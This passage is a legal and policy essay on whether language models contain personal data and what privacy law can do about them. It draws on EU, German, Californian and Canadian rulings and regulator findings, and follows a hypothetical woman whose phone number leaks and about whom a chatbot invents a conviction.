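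The argument from effort depends on facts that have changed. An attacker can check a phone number by dialing it, without needing the training data. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no online safeguards to break. The user who received Marian's number was not attacking anything. Barmina and colleagues' results support Hamburg's view that ordinary prompts rarely produce long copies, but this is a weaker claim than Hamburg's conclusion that no language model stores personal data.

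Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is made from personal data but doesn't contain any. Other German authorities seem less convinced. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the state's authority considers that people can be identifiable from data in numerical code, and it expects AI providers to check whether outsiders could obtain personal data through the output. The federal commissioner opened a consultation on AI models by stating that they can reproduce personal information verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

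### The test of likelihood

Ireland's authority had meanwhile asked the EDPB for a common European position. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) declined to give one answer for all models. It reasoned that a model's parameters may still contain "absorbed" personal data, even if they look nothing like the original text. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

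Some models cannot count as anonymous because they are designed to produce personal data. The EDPB's examples are a model adjusted on one person's recordings to mimic their voice, and a model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. If the fraudster's service had built a separate model of Marian's voice, the first example would cover it. A service that only imitates a short clip when it is used may store none of her data in its model's weights.

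Whether other models contain personal data depends on context. Employees have fewer ways to attack an internal tool than the public has to attack a model on the open web. Authorities should look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether it used training methods that limit memorization, and which attacks it tested. An output filter helps against attacks made through queries, but not against someone who obtains the weights. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If the developer cannot document its claim that the model is anonymous, the authority may find that the developer has breached its duty to prove compliance.

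This fits the experiments better than Hamburg's rule does, because it lets the answer vary with repetition, model size and access, all of which affect extraction. But the standard is severe, because data about one person are enough to make the whole model non-anonymous. Staufer found recoverable facts about most of the people he tested. A general-purpose chatbot that can output a well-known politician's date of birth would have difficulty meeting this standard. In practice, "case by case" may therefore apply only to small models trained for narrow jobs, such as sorting invoices.

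The EDPB also doesn't say how small a likelihood must be to count as insignificant. A developer could test its model and find a one-in-a-million chance per query that it outputs Marian's number, but still not know whether that is low enough.

### Whose means of identification count

The Court of Justice has not decided whether a language model contains personal data, but its September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* bears on the question. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Board had the key linking the codes to people, and Deloitte had no access to it. The Court held that such data are not automatically personal for everyone who receives them. According to White & Case's (2026) summary,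 their status depends on whether the recipient could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used.

Applied to models, this could mean that the same file is personal data in one company's hands and not in another's. David Rosenthal, a Swiss technology lawyer, had proposed something close to this in VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). He would judge a model from the position of the people who prompt it and can see its answers. A company whose staff only ask it to summarize contracts would then have little to worry about, while a private detective using the same model to look people up would be processing personal data.

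The ruling probably changes less for Marian than it might seem. The difficulty in *SRB* was finding out whose comments Deloitte held, but a user who asks for Marian's number has already identified her by typing her name. It is uncertain whether the model will output her number, and *SRB* does not address that.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would have written the relative approach of *SRB* into Article 4(1) of the GDPR by tying the definition of personal data to the means available to each holder. A draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) repeated the Court's view that identification is not reasonably likely where it is prohibited by law or would take disproportionate effort. That wording would have given some support to Hamburg's argument about attacks.

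The change is not in force. A leaked draft of 20 February 2026 from the Cypriot presidency of the Council dropped the new definition, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The member states' October position also omits it and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), according to White. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the deletion because it lets the EDPB, which also guides the law's enforcement, set the law's limits. *SRB* remains binding in any case, since the proposal was largely meant to codify what the Court had said.

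### California's answer

Only California's legislature, among these jurisdictions, has expressly addressed the question. Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect on 1 January 2025, provides that personal information under the state's consumer privacy law can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files and AI systems that can output personal information.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records how the bill's wording changed from an earlier draft, which named the weights of neural networks. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared language models to .zip files and argued that a business could otherwise use a model to pack up personal information and sell it. Industry groups objected that weights are mathematical values from which nobody can retrieve identifiable information, and that companies could not search them to answer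 a deletion request. Bauer-Kahan then agreed to replace the reference to weights with "systems". A coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, still asked the governor to veto the bill, partly because it did not define AI systems.

The comparison with a .zip file is only partly accurate. A .zip file gives back every byte, and Hamburg is correct that no key restores a model's whole training collection. But Marian needs to show only that the model contains one phone number, which doesn't require restoring the whole collection.

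Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the new wording doesn't settle whether a model contains personal information. A system includes the filters and user interface as well as the model, so the law can recognize that a system may be capable of outputting personal information without saying that the model itself contains any. The legislature's own analysis suggested that companies could respond to deletion requests by filtering the output, which would be odd if the aim were to remove data from the weights.

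AB 1008 might not help Marian even if she lived in California. The state's privacy law excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the public, and she put the number on the event page herself. The bill originally removed this exception for mass scraping, but Bauer-Kahan agreed to delete that provision after industry groups said it violated free speech. Although the final law takes a broad view of where personal information can be, it still excludes web data covered by the exception.

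### Two copyright courts

Courts have faced the same technical question in copyright cases, because a model that contains a protected work may be an unlawful copy of it. In November 2025, judges in Munich and London gave different answers within a week of each other.

The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Regional Court found that simple prompts made ChatGPT produce the lyrics largely word for word, and that they were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this memorization was itself a reproduction. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training data and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court did not think it mattered that the lyrics existed only as probability values, because something can be a copy even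 if people need technical help to perceive it.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image model. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

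The decisions differ partly because the evidence differed. GEMA could show the court near-complete lyrics, while the London court had no comparable finding that the weights held Getty's pictures. The experiments also give reason to expect a model to memorize song lyrics, because many websites repeat them. The two decisions are compatible if a model can contain some of its training data and not the rest.

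The Munich judgment was open to appeal when the court gave it, and in December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to take the point about infringing copies to the Court of Appeal. Both decisions also apply a different test from data protection law. Copyright protects the expression of a work, so a model that paraphrases a song may not infringe, whereas a model that gives Marian's address in new words still discloses it. The Munich reasoning is still a problem for Hamburg's position, because lyrics consist of tokens too, and the court did not accept that a text disappears when it is broken into tokens.

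### Downloading an open-weight model

The disagreement has its clearest practical effect on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a clinic in Cork installs one on its own server to draft letters. Under Hamburg's view, data protection law does not apply to storing the model. The clinic must still properly handle what its staff type in and what the system produces, and should take precautions against extraction. If the developer turns out to have trained the model unlawfully, only the developer is responsible for that.

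Under the EDPB's opinion, the clinic would be storing personal data about strangers unless the model is anonymous. It would need its own lawful basis and would have to check how the developer obtained the data, including whether an authority or a court had already found a breach. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the clinic can use it even if the training was unlawful, because the GDPR would not apply to the model's operation. A hobbyist who runs the same model at home may fall under the household exemption whether or not the model is anonymous.

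Under the opinion, authorities can also order a developer to erase a model if a milder measure would not be enough. A company that keeps its only copy on its own servers can do this. But a developer that has published its weights may not know who holds them, and it cannot delete them from other people's computers or install a filter there. Francis and colleagues add that if models contain personal information, buying or licensing one would carry the same obligations as buying a large database about people. Removing one person's details from the weights, if it is possible, is a separate technical problem known as unlearning.

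A Court of Justice ruling on a model with proven memorization would settle the legal principle in Europe. The court would have to decide whether a high probability of producing someone's details amounts to storing them, and whether to consider only the means available to the model's holder or those available to anyone. Legislators could answer the same questions, but the member states' decision to leave the definition of personal data unchanged makes that less likely for now.

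Even with a ruling, authorities would need an agreed way to measure extraction. Staufer's method is a start because it tests for information about individuals, but it would have to cover private people and details such as phone numbers, compare the results with chance, and specify how many queries and how much prior knowledge an attacker should be assumed to have. The threshold for an insignificant likelihood would then be a number that developers could test against. Such tests could prove that a model holds someone's details, but not that it lacks them, because, as Wei and colleagues stress about their own tests, any such measurement is a lower bound on what the model has memorized.

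## Whether limits on training data prevent later harm

If the charity run's web page had never entered the training data, the model could not have memorized Marian's mobile number, and nobody would need to decide whether the model contained it. This is the simplest argument for stopping harm at collection. A developer can leave a page out of a training run fairly easily, but removing its contents from a finished model is hard. According to Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the EDPB acknowledges this difficulty in its draft guidelines on scraping. The Hubble experiment also supports the argument, since models memorized a detail less when it appeared fewer times in training.

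The case for preventing later harm by limiting training data depends on whether the law gets developers to collect less data and on how much of the harm originates in that data.

### Permission in Canada, a balancing test in Europe

Canadian privacy law is based on consent, which can sometimes be implied. But under guidelines from the federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm.

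In Europe, developers mostly rely on legitimate interests, and *Caught in the web*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reads the EDPB's draft as effectively ruling out consent for scraping. The developer carries out the balancing test itself, without asking anyone for permission. Marian can object under Article 21 of the GDPR for reasons connected with her situation, and the developer must then stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds that override hers. But she has to know about the scraping and object in time, because a developer can drop her page from its next training run and leave the current model unchanged.

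The legitimate-interests test has three steps, and a developer must pass all of them.

Having a legitimate interest is the easiest requirement to meet. A commercial aim can qualify, such as Meta's economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product, described in Taylor Wessing's *OLG Köln zu Training von Meta-KI-Modellen mit Nutzerdaten* (2025). The EDPB also says the purpose of the scraping must be lawful, so a company that collected portraits to build a tool for making fake nude images of real people would presumably fail this requirement.

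Necessity is harder to show, because the developer must have no equally good way of reaching its goal with less personal data. The EDPB suggests that developers consider artificial data, define precisely what they want to collect, and skip websites that clearly oppose scraping or that typically hold certain kinds of data. After collection, they can run filters that recognise personal details by their format. Marian's number suits such a filter because Irish mobile numbers have a standard format, and a model can learn that format from invented numbers. The filter is less suited to a forum post about a neighbour's illness, which has no standard format.

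The next step is to weigh the developer's interest against the interests of the people in the data. The huge scale of scraping and people's usual lack of knowledge of it count against the developer, but precautions count in its favour. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* concludes that a developer is much more likely to pass this test if it filters and pseudonymises data, publishes lists of the sites it scrapes, offers an opt-out and takes measures against memorization. The test therefore rewards developers for reducing risk but does not require them to leave personal data alone. The EDPB took comments on the draft guidelines until 30 October 2026.

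A developer is in effect the first to judge its own compliance, and it usually holds the only evidence of whether its precautions work. Canada's regulators faced this difficulty when they investigated OpenAI.

### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

The case began in April 2023, when one person complained that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their information without consent. A month later, Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner replaced the case with a broader investigation, run jointly with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026 in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

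The four regulators examined ChatGPT as it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They considered safeguards that OpenAI added later, but did not assess later models, OpenAI's image and video tools, or how business customers and individuals used ChatGPT.

Most of the investigators' evidence came from OpenAI, through written submissions and interviews with employees. They also tested ChatGPT as ordinary users in the federal office's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. They asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but the company refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. Their finding that the training data "necessarily" included medical details, political beliefs and information about children is therefore an inference. It is a fairly safe one because the data ran to trillions of words, more than 99% of it came from publicly accessible websites, and OpenAI confirmed that it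 had not screened out social media or sites aimed at children.

The regulators accepted that building a chatbot is a legitimate purpose. Quebec's regulator also accepted OpenAI's argument that a model must see how personal information fits into sentences. But all four found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information from the web and licensed sources. OpenAI said no less intrusive method would have worked as well. The regulators replied that OpenAI had since introduced a filter for personal details, which they took as showing that a less intrusive method would have been available "with innovation and forethought".

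That reasoning relies on hindsight. A filter that works in 2026 is weak evidence that OpenAI could have built one at a comparable cost before it launched ChatGPT in 2022. The regulators' argument about the choice of websites was stronger, since leaving out sites aimed at children requires no new technology.

OpenAI claimed that people had given implied consent, citing an Alberta court ruling that people who post online without using privacy settings expect search engines to index what they post. The regulators replied that a search engine leads users to a page, while ChatGPT writes new text, and that nobody could have expected their old posts to train a technology they had never heard of. Often someone else had posted the information. This reasoning would favour Marian if she lived in Toronto, because she put her number online so that runners could reach her, years before the public knew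 about chatbots like ChatGPT.

OpenAI also trained its models on a selection of users' chats. All four regulators considered this proportionate, given the safeguards, but the federal, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners found that it required express consent. OpenAI showed new users a notice only once. Until April 2024, people who opted out in their account settings also had to give up their chat history. By October 2023, only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out, which suggests that systems relying on people to object may work poorly.

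OpenAI said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, and that in an internal evaluation GPT-3.5 blocked 98% of such information and GPT-4 blocked all of it. It did not corroborate these claims. The regulators found that its categories of such information were narrower than the law's, and that it could not measure whether ChatGPT repeated opinions or rumours about people. They concluded that OpenAI needed express consent to disclose information that was sensitive or that people would not expect it to disclose. On this view, giving Marian's private number to a stranger would probably be unlawful even if the stranger meant well.

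### Why the four regulators reached different outcomes

The regulators agreed about what OpenAI had done with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but disagreed about whether its later changes were enough. They also made findings on accuracy and individual rights. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists the outcomes, and the full findings give the reasons.

| Regulator | Outcome on consent | Main reason |
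|---|---|---|
| Federal | Conditionally resolved | New safeguards and greater public awareness make implied consent possible |
| British Columbia | Unresolved | People did not give OpenAI their information for an obvious purpose, or receive notice and a chance to decline |
| Alberta | Unresolved | People did not voluntarily give OpenAI their information for training, or receive notice and a chance to decline |
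| Quebec | Unresolved | OpenAI could not document that people had been properly informed or had consented |

Under PIPEDA, the federal commissioner has some discretion to decide when consent is implied. He reasoned that most people have now heard of chatbots and are more likely to expect developers to train chatbots on public web pages. OpenAI had also retired the two old models and reduced the personal information in its new training data. He therefore accepted implied consent for future models as long as OpenAI keeps the risk to privacy low.

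This comes close to the European balancing test under another name. Oddly, the spread of ChatGPT helped create the expectations that now count towards consent. The federal commissioner conceded that future training data will probably still include private individuals' information, some of it posted years ago by other people without those individuals' knowledge. People who didn't know their information was online can hardly be said to have consented to its use, even implicitly.

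The statutes in British Columbia and Alberta are less flexible. They list the conditions under which a company may treat someone as having consented, and those conditions do not include changing public expectations or lower risk. A web scraper has no contact with the people whose details it copies, so it will rarely meet them. A better filter would not change this unless it removed all personal information. Both commissioners declined to rule on later models that they had not examined.

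Quebec's regulator took a different approach. It accepted that a reasonable, well-informed person knows that others may reuse what they publish online. But it expected OpenAI to check where information came from and whether people had been informed, and not to collect it if in doubt. Since September 2023, Quebec law has also required companies to set privacy settings to their most protective level by default. ChatGPT's setting for training on chats was on by default, and the regulator found that this broke the law.

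Federal law thus lets a developer continue if it reduces the harm, while in the two western provinces the test is whether the people concerned agreed. The federal approach gives OpenAI a stronger reason to invest in a filter, but only if the regulator can tell whether the filter works.

### What the filter removes

OpenAI's tool masks identifying details, such as names and phone numbers, in web pages, licensed data and chats before they are used for training. According to OpenAI, the tool uses context to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. It is meant to hide a politician's home address but keep the office address. If a page contains an opinion about a private person, the tool can mask the name so that the opinion is no longer linked to that person.

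Marian would be a difficult case. Her practice's number is there for patients to find, her mobile number is not, and both look alike.

OpenAI gave the regulators results from two of its own tests. On the PII Masking 300k benchmark, a public collection of test texts, the tool found 98–99% of the personal details and wrongly flagged 3–6% of the text instances. OpenAI had first adjusted the tool on a small part of the same collection, so it may do worse on unfamiliar text. The company also compared the tool's decisions with human labels on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts, and reported substantial agreement and much better results than its previous filter.

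Suppose these rates held for real web pages and a detail appeared on 16 of them, the number of repeats after which the Hubble team could almost always recover a biographical detail. If the filter missed each copy independently with a probability of 2%, an average of 0.32 copies would remain, and the chance of two or more remaining would be about 4%. In practice the misses would not be independent, since a filter that fails to recognise an unusual format on one page will probably fail on every page that copied it. Even so, a filter with these rates should prevent most memorization that results from repetition.

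OpenAI's figures show how many personal details the filtering tool detects in text, but not how often a model trained on the filtered text gives out personal information. The federal commissioner relied on the company's account in accepting that the tool can significantly reduce that risk. OpenAI agreed to send quarterly reports until it has met a list of commitments with deadlines. These cover matters such as clearer notices, easier data exports and the protection of retired datasets, but they do not include an outside test of the tool.

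### Meta and the Cologne court

Meta's case tested how the European approach works when a company trains on its own users' data. In 2024 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. That June, after complaints from noyb, it paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead authority under the one-stop-shop. It then revised its notices, made its objection form easier to use, and added measures to filter and de-identify the data.

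Meta was due to begin training in late May 2025, about a year later than it had first planned, according to Freshfields (2025). Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA* reports that Meta notified users in the app or by email. A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later.

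The judges went through the same three steps. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, they found that training AI was a legitimate purpose and that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive option, since training undoubtedly required large amounts of data and nobody could reliably anonymise all of it. In the balancing step, they gave weight to the fact that Meta had informed users the year before and that users could object. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, whom the court heard, also thought the processing legally possible for posts published after mid-2024. Users could have known about Meta's plan by then, but someone who posted in 2012 had no way of knowing, and could only protect themselves by objecting in 2025.

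The Cologne judges and the Canadian regulators reached nearly opposite conclusions on necessity, partly because Meta could contact its users and offer them a choice before training, whereas OpenAI had scraped the pages of people it could not contact. The court also had to decide in urgent proceedings, on the evidence then available.

The ruling is final in those proceedings, but the parties can still bring a full case. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* notes that the ruling does not bind other courts, and predicts criticism because the court let Meta's interest prevail even though the posts may contain sensitive data and information about minors. Restricting training to adults' accounts does not keep out information about children, since parents write about them.

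The right to object has a similar gap. If Marian had no Facebook account and a friend had posted her number there publicly, Meta would have sent its notice to the friend but not to her. The EDPB's draft guidelines will not settle how much this matters, because they cover only data scraped from outside sources, not a company's own data.

### The proposed EU rule on training

The Digital Omnibus would write into the GDPR the legal basis that Meta relied on. The European Commission's original proposal contained a new Article 88c, which would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The member states resisted at first, and a compromise text of 15 April 2026 rejected the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the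 matter as settled. By October the member states had changed their minds, and their negotiating position includes such an article.

Cornelißen notes that developers already rely on legitimate interests, so the main effect would be to remove doubt about whether they may do so. The balancing test would remain. Companies would have to provide safeguards and a right to object whenever they use personal data in AI, whatever their legal basis, whereas the right to object now generally depends on that basis.

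The text is stricter about sensitive data such as health information. A company could not collect such data deliberately, and it would have to delete any it found that had entered its training data incidentally. If deletion was technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. In that case, the rule relies on controlling the output rather than limiting collection.

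Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position, and calls the legal basis for training rather shaky. In *AI*, noyb complains of "massive loopholes". Parliament must still adopt its own position and negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until they agree, developers have to rely on the existing Article 6 and accept the risk that an authority or court will weigh the interests differently.

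### Harms that need nothing from the training data

None of these rules would have stopped the man who uploaded Marian's portrait or the fraudster with her podcast. An image model learns from pictures of many people how faces, bodies and light generally look, and a voice model learns from recordings of many people how speech sounds. Deleting every picture and recording of Marian from the training data would leave those abilities almost unchanged, because the user supplies her portrait or a recording of her voice. In 2024, X committed not to train its chatbot Grok on certain posts by European users, but that did not prevent Grok from making sexual images of real people.

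A different limit, excluding all sexual images from the training data, might help with the deepfake. The model would probably be worse at producing such images, whoever was in the uploaded photograph. But data protection law is an awkward basis for requiring this, because the aim would be to limit what the model can do, not to protect the people in the training images. People who download an open-weight model could also train it further on the missing material. For voices, developers have no comparable category to exclude, because a model that can read a novel aloud in a natural voice has already learned most of what it needs for a fraudulent phone call.

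Text models can also produce harm that cleaner training data would not prevent. No page contained the claim that a court had convicted Marian of fraud, so a filter had no such claim to remove. Masking her name might make the model less likely to recognise her and more likely to answer that it has no information about her. But it might also leave the model with fewer facts about her, making false claims more likely. OpenAI's tests of its filter do not show which effect is stronger.

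Even if the developer had masked Marian's number in every training document, a chatbot with web search could find it on the charity run's page if that page were still online.

### Evidence that collection rules work

The leaked phone number is therefore the harm that limits on collection are best suited to prevent. To measure how well they prevent it, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They could use the Hubble team's method of planting invented people in the training data, but they would also need to vary the format of details such as phone numbers. A large fall in correct answers about these people would show that the filter had reduced memorization. The researchers should test with ordinary questions as well as attacks, and do so before the developer trains the model to refuse, since a refusal can hide a number that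 the model has memorized.

The number of questions also limits what a test can show. If *n* independent questions produce no leak, the tester can rule out only leak rates above about 3/*n* per question, at 95% confidence. After a thousand clean answers, the leak rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean answers.

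Tests on invented people would not show that a law had protected real ones, so regulators could also compare commercial models from before and after a developer changed its data collection, using details of volunteers who appear on the web about equally often. In Meta's case, they could compare people who objected with similar people who did not. If the models revealed as much about both groups, the objections would have achieved little. Either comparison would require Meta or OpenAI to give independent testers access to its models and training records, which OpenAI refused to give the Canadian regulators.

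## Correcting and deleting what a model says about a person

Filtering the training data would not prevent the invented conviction, so Marian has to deal with the chatbot's answer itself. Data protection law imposes a duty of accuracy that she can rely on, and gives her rights to see, correct and erase information about her. Defamation law might give her damages.

### Rights written for files

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and how accurate the data must be depends on their purpose. This duty and the rights to access and correct data suit an office file, where a clerk can find a line about a person, copy it for them and replace it.

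Search engines could also be made to fit data protection law. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask a search engine to stop listing certain pages under their names. Google receives about 47,000 such requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals, according to figures Staufer cites. Google can carry them out because a search index is a list connecting words to pages, and deleting a connection leaves the rest of the list intact.

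A language model has no such list. The invented conviction is even harder to locate than a memorized phone number, because the model generates it when someone asks and may name a different crime the next time. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a defamation case in Delaware, Judge Adams (2026) lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about the activist Robby Starbuck in about two months of 2025. Google does not contend that any of them are true. They include claims of a conviction for violating a restraining order, another for assault in 2001, a shooting, and the abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist, so correcting one would not have corrected the others.

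### What OpenAI does with a request

The Canadian investigation of OpenAI, whose main findings concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describes in unusual detail how a developer handles these rights. Suppose the landlord used ChatGPT and Marian writes to OpenAI.

Marian might begin by asking OpenAI what data it has about her. Users can download their account details and chats, in files that the regulators found very difficult to read, but Marian may not have an account. OpenAI says its training data have no index of people, so each search needs custom software and a lot of computing power, and could expose other people's details. It releases only what it can tie to one person through an identifier such as an email address or phone number. If Marian gives only a common name, OpenAI will just tell her whether the name appears. Even complete access would not show her the conviction, because it isn't in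 the training data.

If Marian asks for a correction, OpenAI first verifies that the information is about her. It does not correct or block information it cannot link to the person asking, and it gave the regulators no figure for how many requests fail this check. OpenAI could probably link the mobile number to Marian, but the conviction may be harder to link because it appears with only her name, profession and town.

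OpenAI then checks whether the model produces the statement. It asks for proof that the statement is wrong and for links to the chats in which it appeared. Marian may not have a link, since the chat is in the landlord's account. Repeating the landlord's question is an unreliable substitute. If the conviction turns up in one answer out of 50, an OpenAI employee who asks 20 times has about a one in three chance of seeing it.

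If OpenAI confirms the error, it assesses each case individually, taking into account whether the person is a public figure. It may then try fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on selected examples. The regulators accepted that it may be "almost impossible" to guarantee that the false statement never returns.

When fine-tuning does not work, OpenAI puts the person's name or another verified detail on a blocklist. Separate filters check users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers for it, and ChatGPT then declines to respond or leaves the detail out. The model itself does not change. This remedy can hurt someone with a business, because patients who ask ChatGPT about Marian's practice may get no answer either. A simple name filter would also block answers about anyone who shares her name. OpenAI says it can now block one wrong detail about a public figure while allowing accurate ones, but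 it did not describe the same arrangement for private individuals.

With its newest measure, OpenAI can nudge the model to search the web before it answers a question about someone who has requested a correction. The result depends on what is online about the person. Marian's website lists her opening hours and treatments, but nothing on it contradicts the false claim that she has a criminal record. A model that uses the page would probably still do better than one that doesn't.

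Requests for deletion work much the same way. Canadian privacy law gives people no explicit right to deletion, but they can withdraw their consent, and companies may keep information only as long as they need it. OpenAI blocks verified details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training. It may refuse if the person is a public figure, which generally means someone with a Wikipedia page.

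The regulators found that OpenAI had not given people adequate ways to see, correct and delete their information in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and Quebec's regulator consider this part of the case conditionally resolved because of OpenAI's newer measures. The federal office wrote that people now have "an adequate mechanism" for correcting information in the model's outputs. So it accepts suppression as a form of correction, as long as users no longer see the error.

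### How often models are wrong about people

OpenAI released ChatGPT without measuring how accurate it was about people. In OpenAI's own tests, which covered subjects such as history, mathematics and code, GPT-4 was 70 to 80% accurate, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. The regulators concluded that 20 to 50% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and subject. OpenAI objected that the tests did not measure overall accuracy or accuracy about individuals. When asked for figures that did, it cited an outside study that reported a 3% hallucination rate, but that study measured how often a model adds false material when summarising a document it is given.

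OpenAI later published results from PersonQA, which tests models on publicly known facts about people, without web access. Accuracy averaged 41%, ranging from 15.5% for GPT-oss-20b to 70% for GPT-4.5. The remaining answers include cases where a model said it didn't know, as well as inventions. GPT-oss-20b, which scored lowest, is an open-weight model that people can run without OpenAI's blocklist.

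OpenAI reported much lower error rates for GPT-5-thinking. On FActScore, a test that asks for biographies of notable people, the model's hallucination rate was 1.0% with web browsing and 3.7% without. OpenAI said the model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as its earlier model o3.

These percentages are not comparable with the PersonQA scores, because FActScore breaks a biography into single claims and measures the share that are false. If a biography contains 20 claims and the errors are independent, a rate of 3.7% means a 53% chance of at least one false claim, and a rate of 1.0% means an 18% chance. Many of those errors would be harmless, such as a wrong year of graduation. The test covers notable people, and the web contains far more about them than about Marian, so the results are weak evidence for her case. The test also does not distinguish invented crimes from wrong dates.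 OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5, and their error rates may differ.

The regulators had recommended that OpenAI assess the general accuracy of personal information in ChatGPT's answers, or have someone qualified do so. OpenAI's final commitments included a link to its article "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?" but no new assessment. The federal commissioner treated the accuracy complaint as conditionally resolved because of the GPT-5 results, the training-data filter and web search. His office acknowledged that web search does not always run, so part of the problem remains.

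### The same evidence under four accuracy rules

PIPEDA requires information to be as accurate as its purposes require. OpenAI described its general purpose as producing relevant text by predicting the next likely word, which would make accuracy almost irrelevant. The regulators looked instead at what OpenAI allows people to do with ChatGPT. They reasoned that a mistake in assessing a housing application can do serious harm, while one in a wedding speech matters little. OpenAI's policies prohibited automated high-stakes decisions without human review but let people use ChatGPT to support such decisions, as Marian's landlord did.

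Users therefore needed to know how far they could trust an answer. The regulators found that the warning about mistakes appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page, away from the answer. GPT-3.5 also gave no sources. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and repeated the claim when the tester questioned it.

All four regulators had this evidence, but their statutes impose the duty of accuracy in different situations.

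| Regulator | When information must be accurate | Finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | As far as the purposes of its use require | Violation |
| Alberta | As far as is reasonable for the organisation's purposes in collecting, using or disclosing it | Violation |
| British Columbia | When the organisation is likely to use it for a decision affecting the person, or to disclose it to another organisation | Violation where outputs served such a decision or went to another organisation |
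| Quebec | When someone uses it to make a decision about the person | No violation found |

Section 11 of Quebec's statute suits a case such as a bank refusing a loan because of an error in its own file. The bank holds the information, makes the decision and can check the facts first. Quebec's regulator did not find a violation by OpenAI because it had no proof that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information to make decisions about people. It still encouraged OpenAI to follow the accuracy recommendations.

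In Marian's case, ChatGPT supplies the false claim and the landlord makes the decision. If he rents out flats as a business in Quebec, the duty might fall on him, although he doesn't know the claim is false. British Columbia's rule would apply to OpenAI more easily if the landlord is a company, because ChatGPT has then disclosed the information to another organisation. Quebec's rule spares businesses from verifying everything they hold, but it leaves a gap when one company generates an error and somebody else acts on it.

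### noyb's two complaints

European law does not require such a decision, and noyb has used the accuracy principle against OpenAI twice. The first complaint, filed in Austria on 29 April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that Max Schrems, noyb's co-founder, confirmed he was that person. OpenAI told him that it could not stop ChatGPT from generating the false date. It could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Datenschutz notizen's *A closer look at noyb's complaint against OpenAI* recounts that when Schrems asked for his data, OpenAI sent only account information.

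A wrong birth date is a useful test case because it is clearly a factual error and does little harm. It isolates the legal question of whether a company may keep producing a falsehood that it says it cannot fix. No authority had answered that question by late 2025. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement, then decided that it did not have sole responsibility for the case. In January 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to its complaint-handling unit, and the log still listed it as pending almost a year later.

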